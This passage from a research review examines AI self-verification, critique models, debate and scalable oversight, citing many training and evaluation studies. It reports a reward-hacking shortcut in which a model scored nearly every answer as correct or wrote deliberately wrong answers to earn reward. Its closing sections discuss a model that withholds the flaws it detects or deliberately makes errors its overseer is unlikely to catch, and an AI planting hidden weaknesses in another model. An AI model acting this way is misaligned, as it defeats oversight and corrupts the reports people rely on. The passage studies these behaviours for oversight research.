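| 1.5B, trained to solve | 20.2 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| 1.5B, trained to judge | 21.7 | 62.3 | 45.6 |
| 3B, trained to solve | 28.5 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| 3B, trained to judge | 29.5 | 65.7 | 59.8 |
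| 7B, trained to solve | 38.9 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
| 7B, trained to judge | 38.4 | 69.5 | 64.5 |

Models trained only to judge answers were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The 7B model trained to judge also used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. Training to solve barely improved the smallest model's judging and made the 3B model's worse. But it improved the 7B model's judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as training to judge did (5.0 points). The asymmetry may therefore shrink in models larger than 7B, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

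Alternating between training to solve and training to judge gave the best average for both the 1.5B model (22.7 percent) and the 7B model (40.3 percent). Judging skill also helped in selecting answers. Adding the 1.5B model's own verdicts to a majority vote on MATH-500 raised accuracy by 1.2 points for the version trained to judge and lowered it by 1.2 points for the version trained to solve.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) suggests that the result depends on whether the model is judging final answers or full chains of thought. Models that improved at solving tended to get better at judging final answers but worse at judging full chains of thought, with a correlation of −0.53 for chains of thought.

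There is similar evidence for VLMs. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to pick the better of two responses, using 40,000 pairs labelled by people or GPT models. With the same reasoning prompt, its average score rose from 43.2 to 45.8 percent on nine image-reasoning tests and from 62.0 to 68.1 percent on two judging tests. Four models trained from the same base to answer questions all judged worse than the base did. One scored 32 percent, well below chance for a choice between two responses, so its problem may have been the answer format.

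Training one model to both answer and judge can create shortcuts. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a VLM answer a question and then score its own answer from 0 to 1. Most of the answers that earned a reward for verification were correct, so within 17 training steps the model gave nearly every answer a score of 1. When the researchers summed the rewards for answering and judging, the model could earn a high total by writing an obviously wrong answer and scoring it low. Singh and colleagues found the same shortcut with empty programs.

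Qiu and colleagues corrected the model's scores by rewarding it for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. They used this reward to train only how the model scored answers, and a separate reward for answering to train only how it wrote them.

All these methods take their labels from reference answers or outside judges. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, explain that such information helps because a model that can't find an error in its own solution often can when given a reference solution. They use this ability to train a verifier that works without the reference.

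### Self-verified distillation

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) used no reference answers. Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, wrote eight solutions to each of a set of questions in mathematics, science and programming, then checked each solution in three ways. In the cycle-consistency check, the model inferred the question from the solution alone and compared it with the real question. In the other two, it looked for factual and logical errors and judged whether the solution was correct. Each check ran five times, and the system kept a solution only if all 15 verdicts were favourable.

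Requiring a solution to pass the same check 15 times can make a weak check useful. If a correct solution passes each check 98 percent of the time and a wrong one passes 90 percent of the time, a single pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.09, but 15 independent passes multiply them by 3.6. Requiring all 15 passes also rejects about a quarter of the correct solutions, and it does not filter out mistakes that the model approves every time.

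The table shows percent accuracy on two mathematics contests. The last row gives the accuracy when the three checks are used to choose an answer at test time, without training.

| Method | AIME 2026 | HMMT | Maximum model calls per test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3 | 39.3 | 1 |
| Trained after a simple correctness check | 64.7 | 43.7 | 1 |
| Trained after the three checks | 69.3 | 46.0 | 1 |
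| Three checks at test time | 68.0 | 45.3 | 168 |

After training, the model kept the benefit of the checks while using one call instead of up to 168. The average gain was 8.4 points with the three checks and 4.9 with the simple check. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points is the sum of the gains on the two contests. The scores are consistent with 30 problems per contest, so the three checks led the simple check by about one problem on each. The three checks also required three times as many favourable verdicts, so their advantage may come from their strictness rather than their design.

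Filtering was essential for programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. But a strict filter could leave too little to train on when there were few candidates per question. Filtering mattered less in *UniEvo-VL* (2026), where training an image generator on its own corrections raised its main score from 13.5 to 37.9 without verification and to 39.4 with it.

The method also helped Qwen3-0.6B, although Song and colleagues had found almost no self-verification gain in models that small when the models reasoned before scoring. Qwen3-0.6B improved most on GPQA-Diamond, from 16.7 to 26.4 percent. The model may simply have learned to finish its answers in a valid format, since guessing among four options scores 25 percent and Lee and Liang had discarded incomplete solutions before training.

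### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

Even a perfect answer key gives a limited training signal. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation, and an answer can be rewarded even if it contradicts the reasoning before it. In an example from *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), the reasoning arrives at −11, but the response earns the full reward because its final answer, 10, is correct.

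Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with several kinds of reward on questions about images, then tested on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. A language model judged whether the reasoning supported the final answer. The last column of the table counts only answers that were correct and supported by the reasoning.

| Reward during training | Correct (%) | Correct and consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0 | 47.3 |
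| Correct answer only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Answer plus step-by-step scores from a reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Answer plus a separate score for each response | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Answer plus ranking of the correct responses | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Rewarding only the answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the share of responses with correct answers and inconsistent reasoning rose almost as much, from 1.7 to 6.2 percent.

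The ranking method puts all the correct responses to a question into one prompt, and a judge ranks them, with ties allowed. Each response gets one point for every response ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The system divides these points by the number of other correct responses, then subtracts the group's average score. If A ranks first, B and C tie, and D ranks last, their scores after the division are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 and adding the reward of 1 for a correct answer gives totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers get 0, so even a poorly reasoned correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

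On open-ended questions, ranking and answer-only training both reached 44.7 percent accuracy, but ranking cut correct answers with inconsistent reasoning from 3.1 to 0.4 percent.

The judge that ranked the responses received only text, so it couldn't check whether a described detail was in the image. A response could reason consistently from an invented detail and still rank highly. The consistency measure also relied on a text-only judge, which sometimes made mistakes on questions whose answer options appeared only in the image.

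### More reliable, or able to solve more?

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be right more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. To support the second explanation, researchers have to sample the original model many times on the problems that training appeared to fix. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this for 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and its single-sample accuracy on them was 23.5 percent.

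Training can reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-sample accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage with 64 samples from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) found the same pattern with a checker that makes no mistakes. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs to transform text such as names and dates, an interpreter tested them exactly, and the model trained on those that passed. In all four training runs, the trained model had higher coverage than the original with 8 samples but lower coverage with 64. Approved mistakes therefore can't be the only cause of falling coverage, as Song and colleagues' test with an answer key might suggest. Training on correct answers also concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already finds most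 easily. Strozzi summarises an earlier study by Yue and others that found this pattern on visual benchmarks as well as in mathematics and programming.

A model has learned to solve new problems only if the original model fails on them even with a very large number of samples. Sixty-four failures aren't enough, because a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.99^64, or 53 percent. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 samples without a success. The trained model also has to solve the problems repeatedly, and they have to be hard to solve by guessing and absent from its training data.

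Strozzi describes one study with such evidence, ProRL, in which a model given much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks solved problems that the original never solved at any sampling budget tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training seldom does this because there is no success to reward when every sample fails. With a success rate of 1 percent, all eight samples for a problem fail 92 percent of the time. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a harder one until the model can learn from it. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), likewise concludes that new abilities are most likely to appear on problems just beyond what the model can already do.

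Those positive results come from training with verified answers. For models that select their own training data, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that training mostly increased confidence in existing solutions, and that a final round with correct labels brought the largest gains. Lee and Liang report only single-sample accuracy, so their results can't show whether their models learned to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

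## What weak verification means for scalable oversight

Developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers. This stops working once people can't tell which answer is better. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that people can't reliably judge unaided, and most proposals for it rely on the same argument:

1. Judging a piece of work is easier than doing it.
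2. An AI assistant can make judging easier still, for example by pointing out flaws.
3. People with such assistants can therefore supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Scalable oversight relies on the claim that people who have help can judge an answer more easily than they can produce one. When a model generates a correct answer and then selects a wrong one, its failure to judge its own work may be only weak evidence against that claim.

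### Is judging easier than doing?

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Jan Leike, 2022) defends this claim with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can assess staff in far less time than the work takes. Leike also cites peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet two review committees agree on whether to accept it 77 percent of the time.

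That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the committees would still agree 62.5 percent of the time if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since they could make the same mistakes.

Leike also gives some exceptions. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. If the reviewer can't safely run a suspicious program, writing a new one could be easier than finding the flaw in it.

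In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) thinks checking is hard even without deception. The post responds to Paul Christiano, a researcher whose proposals rely on delegating work to AI. Wentworth argues that most household goods, from keyboards to refrigerators, have flaws that buyers would pay to fix if they noticed them. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate safety research to AI, with flaws in the places nobody thinks to check.

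One reply is that Leike's claim is comparative. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is a counterexample only if building a better one would be easier than noticing the flaws, and for almost every buyer it wouldn't be. This answers the objection to the claim as stated, but a check that approves most bad work is nearly useless to an overseer, even if it takes a thousandth of the effort of doing the work.

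A better reply, from the comments under Wentworth's post, is that the overseer can choose which tasks to delegate and which results to accept. Writing a program that stops is easy, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops. An overseer who receives a program too tangled to check can ask for a clearer one. Another commenter points out that this only helps when the overseer is unsure about the work. The dangerous cases are false acceptances, where the overseer feels sure and is wrong.

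Asking a model for clearer work also helps less with images, because an overseer who rejects a confusing explanation of an X-ray must still check the new explanation against the same X-ray.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

For an assistant to help, it has to explain what is wrong. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how well text-only models do this compared with generating answers and detecting flaws. They trained each model to do all three, mainly on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They then compared three scores:

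- **Generation (G)** is the average quality of one answer.
- **Discrimination (D)** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and its own verdicts decide which one to keep.
- **Critique (C)** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and the system keeps the answer with the less serious flaw. A critique counts only if a person, or a program with access to the truth, confirms it.

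The differences between these scores are the three gaps:

GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

The GD gap is the self-verification gain with two candidates. Suppose half of a model's answers are sound. Selecting answers by the model's verdicts raises the share to 62 percent, and selecting by its critiques raises it to 57 percent. The GD gap is then 12 points, the GC gap is 7 and the CD gap is 5. A positive CD gap means that the model's verdicts carry useful information that its critiques don't.

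The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap depended on the task.

| Task | What the critique has to state | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw in the summary | Positive |
| Making every clause of a logical formula true (3-SAT) | A clause that isn't true | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
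| Answering questions about a passage (RACE) | A wrong answer and its correction | Negative |

A negative gap is possible because a person or program corrects the model's critiques but not its verdicts. The model can guess at a flaw, and the person or program discards the guess if it is wrong, which helps the critique score.

On the summaries, the CD gap was about the same for small and large models. Leike called the gap surprisingly small but found it worrying that it didn't shrink in larger models.

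A verdict without an explanation can help an overseer decide which answers to examine first, but it doesn't make examining them any easier. If an assistant only marks "four" as the wrong number of baseball players in a photograph, the overseer has to recount them all. If it also identifies the figure on the left as a spectator, the overseer can check that one figure. An overseer who accepts unexplained verdicts leaves the judging to the model.

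Newer models also detect flaws without always identifying them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with expert-annotated text solutions in fields such as medicine, science and programming. On one set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. The best model correctly described the first error in 69 percent of the flawed solutions. When o3 had a correct solution for comparison, it agreed with the experts 79 percent of the time.

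In the hardest test, each argument reached the right verdict on whether a program was correct but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the flaw 40 percent of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26 percent. Experts often disagreed about these cases, so some of the difficulty may come from the questions themselves. Still, an overseer who checks only whether an assistant's verdicts are right could miss faulty reasoning.

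### What critiques add to human judgement

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. They asked writers to produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, then had other people review them. Reviewers who saw eight critiques found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those working alone. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid whether reviewers had help (71 percent) or not (73 percent). But assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of false ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

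The higher detection rate supports the claim that AI assistance makes judging easier, though the assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. People can also do this task well unaided if they take enough time.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a more realistic task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 trained on human ratings of critiques. To know where the bugs were, they paid programmers to insert subtle errors into working code and describe them. The programmers also tested each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

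CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made itself, and more than 80 percent of the time on inserted bugs.

CriticGPT also invented problems and flagged trivial ones much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so McAleese and colleagues added a setting that controls how many problems the critic raises. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. They weren't more thorough than CriticGPT alone, so the person mainly helped by removing false claims.

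How much false alarms matter depends on how long they take to check. Suppose 10 of 100 answers have a serious flaw, and a critic flags 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound answers. Only 23 percent of its alarms are real. If a person can settle each alarm in a minute, checking 35 alarms is still much faster than reviewing all 100 answers. If each alarm takes as long as a full review, the critic saves less work, and it misses two flaws in either case. A claim about one figure in a photograph is quick to check, but a claim about a faint shadow on a scan may take much longer unless the person is a radiologist.

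McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. For this test, they didn't use the setting that controls how many problems the critic raises. When the critic reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time.

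The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the 24 percent covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged half of the "flawless" answers, that 24 percent would be 12 percent of the total. The second person may also have accepted some false criticisms. Even so, the critic probably found real errors that the first rater had missed.

The study didn't test whether training on these reviews produces a better model. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases from the training data while adding consistent new ones. The new biases would matter because a model can learn to exploit a consistent flaw in its scorer, as happened with the image captions chosen for their human style.

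### Do stronger models make subtler mistakes?

An assistant that catches the errors of today's models might miss those of a more capable one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how error detection depends on the problem, the model that wrote the answer and the model that checks it. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered text-only questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and judged answers from all 15 models. The study measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

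Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but they weren't consistently better at rejecting wrong ones. This is probably because many verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own solution is often wrong, so it rejects correct answers that don't match.

The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected how well verifiers detected errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B.

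Harder questions don't explain this, because the comparison used only problems on which every model gave at least one wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a strong model's mistakes are more coherent. It may overlook a case early and then reason correctly from there, whereas a weak model often contradicts itself.

Errors in the answer key could also explain the result. When the key is wrong, a strong model is more likely to give the true answer, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Similar models also make similar mistakes, which could explain part of the result for two Qwen models. But nearly every verifier showed the same trend across all three subjects, so the trend probably doesn't depend on one pairing.

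A stronger verifier didn't solve the problem. When strong models wrote the answers, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved accuracy only slightly more than using Qwen2.5-7B. Better verifiers made the most difference on problems of medium difficulty answered by weak or mid-sized models. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers levelled off at about 65 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

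These results support the idea that stronger models make subtler mistakes, at least when the verifier stays the same. But overseers can also upgrade the models that assist them. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' summaries were harder to critique, but that the models' ability to critique their own summaries improved faster than the difficulty grew. Jain's finding that a stronger model had a larger selection gap suggests the opposite, but Jain compared only two models. It remains unclear whether the ability to find mistakes improves faster than the mistakes become harder to find on difficult work. None of these comparisons used images.

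### Judging the critique instead of the answer

If an answer is too hard for a person to judge, a critique of it might be easier to judge, and a critique of that critique easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested this with 32 university graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question, explains what is right or wrong with them and gives an answer. A second-level critic also reads two first-level critiques before answering, and so on.

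In the first experiment, people wrote all the answers and critiques. A second-level critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so the fair comparison is with a vote among five people who each answer the question alone. The table shows percent accuracy on 64 questions per task.

| Task | One person's answer | First-level critique | Second-level critique | Vote among five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
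| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 |

Each level improved on the one before, and people usually took less time. But much of the gain over a single answer came from having several people work on the question. On the figure puzzles, the only visual task, second-level critics beat the vote by one question out of 64. Their advantage was clearest in mathematics, where a person can follow an argument and find the faulty step.

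In the second experiment, people judged answers and critiques from two versions of Qwen2.5 on harder questions, on which people working alone were less accurate than the models. The table again shows percent accuracy. The last three columns show people's accuracy after reading AI answers and then successive levels of AI critique.

| Task and model | AI alone | Person alone | With AI answers | With AI critiques too | With a second level of AI critiques |
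|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who read two AI answers did better than a single AI answer in all four settings, even though people working alone did worse than the model. This is some of the most direct evidence that weaker judges can add something to a stronger system. The evidence for recursion is weaker, because adding a second level of AI critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four settings, and most of the differences between levels amount to a few questions.

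Wen and colleagues also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for studying how people choose between different answers, but it removes the cases where oversight matters most, in which every AI answer is wrong and the person has to reject them all.

Models did poorly when they judged each level of critique themselves. On questions that a model usually got wrong or only sometimes got right, Wen and colleagues showed it one correct and one incorrect answer. Qwen2.5-14B then answered correctly 55.5 percent of the time, and Gemma2-9B 42.3 percent. When both answers shown were wrong, Qwen answered correctly only 1.1 percent of the time. Another level of critique can't help much if the model can't tell which of two answers is right.

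### Debate and the judge who can't see the picture

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. A critic can reject both answers or accept what they agree on, but a debater has to argue for one of them.

Recchia and colleagues summarise earlier text experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one system argue for an answer assigned at random. The same judge was also more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Wen and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with promise on reading comprehension but limited benefits across a broader range of reasoning tasks. In much of this work, the judge had to answer questions about a short story without having read it.

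A similar test for images would hide the picture from the judge. The original debate proposal, from 2018, included a toy experiment roughly like this, which Saunders and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. It used images of handwritten digits and showed the judge only a few pixels. The judge can check a pixel, so this task is easier than judging a verbal dispute about a picture.

Suppose one debater says there are three baseball players in an image and the other says there are four. If they disagree about one figure, the question is simple for a judge who can see an enlarged crop of it, but a judge who sees only text has to choose between "wearing a uniform" and "wearing a jacket" and may side with the better writer. Debate also can't help if both debaters misread the figure in the same way, because neither has a reason to raise the issue.

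Some true claims are also hard to defend, and some false ones are hard to refute. Leike discusses the claim that a large number is prime. A divisor would prove the claim false, but finding one can be extremely difficult, even for an honest debater. Leike argues that an overseer should reject work whose author can't give evidence for it. This is safe, but it also rejects correct work when a model has a reliable intuition that it can't explain. Image recognition may depend heavily on such intuitions.

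### Which results carry over to a human overseer?

When a model judges its own answer to an image question, it often repeats the original misreading, and it accepts its own errors more readily than other models' errors. These failures depend on using the same model twice, though a different model may share some of the misreadings. A person looking at the image has a separate visual system, so the high false acceptance rates from self-verification don't predict how often people will approve the same wrong answers.

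In Zhou and colleagues' study, models judged other models as well as themselves. Coherent mistakes were harder to detect, which could plausibly be true for people too, since they also find well-argued solutions convincing. The study's explanation for why verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems should apply to anyone who checks an answer by solving the problem again. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't confirm either point for people.

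A model that is poor at selecting among its own answers can still be a useful assistant if a person can pick out the right critique. Suppose each critique has a 15 percent chance of naming the real flaw. If the critiques are independent, at least one of eight will name it 73 percent of the time. Coverage therefore matters more than selection for an assistant, provided that the person can quickly dismiss the other critiques. But if the model misreads an image the same way every time, all eight critiques will miss the flaw.

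People need this help least on ordinary photographs. On ViVerBench, they were much better than the best model at judging whether a picture matches its description. The difficult cases, such as medical scans, aerial photographs and long videos, need expert knowledge or contain too much to examine. The gains with CriticGPT don't show that an assistant would help with these cases. A programmer can often test a claimed bug by running the code, but someone without medical training may have no way to test a claim about a scan.

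### Unable to tell, or unwilling to say?

Oversight also depends on whether an assistant reports what it detects. A model with a large selection gap may be unable to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, or its correct answers may be lucky guesses. It could also recognise the correct answers and report the wrong ones anyway. The gap can be the same size in all three cases, so its size can't establish that a model is withholding anything.

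A positive CD gap is closer to such evidence but still isn't enough. A model may detect a flaw that it can't put into words. Saunders and colleagues also point out that a discriminator could learn to recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, without finding the mistake in the text.

To find out whether a model has information that its verdicts don't reflect, researchers can train it on answers labelled right or wrong, then test its verdicts on new questions. Leike argues that relevant knowledge would be hard to hide from this training, because it can pick up any simple internal signal that predicts the label. If a little training makes the verdicts much better, the model probably already had useful information that it wasn't reporting. But the training might also have taught the model to judge, and a model can fail to report information without intending to conceal it.

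A more direct test would have the model check the same answers while varying the consequences of its verdict. A model that can't recognise an error should miss it about as often whether or not reporting it leads to, say, more restrictions on the model. If it misses the error mainly when reporting it has bad consequences for the model, inability doesn't explain the misses well.

Whether an error is honest or deliberate affects which remedies could work. An enlarged crop or a second model can help with an honest misreading. A model that makes errors deliberately can choose the ones its overseer is least likely to notice, so the overseer's average detection rate on ordinary mistakes would overstate how many of these it catches. The programmers in McAleese et al. did a mild version of this when they looked for bugs that the critic sometimes missed. A capable model could search for much longer,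 and for errors that the critic always misses.
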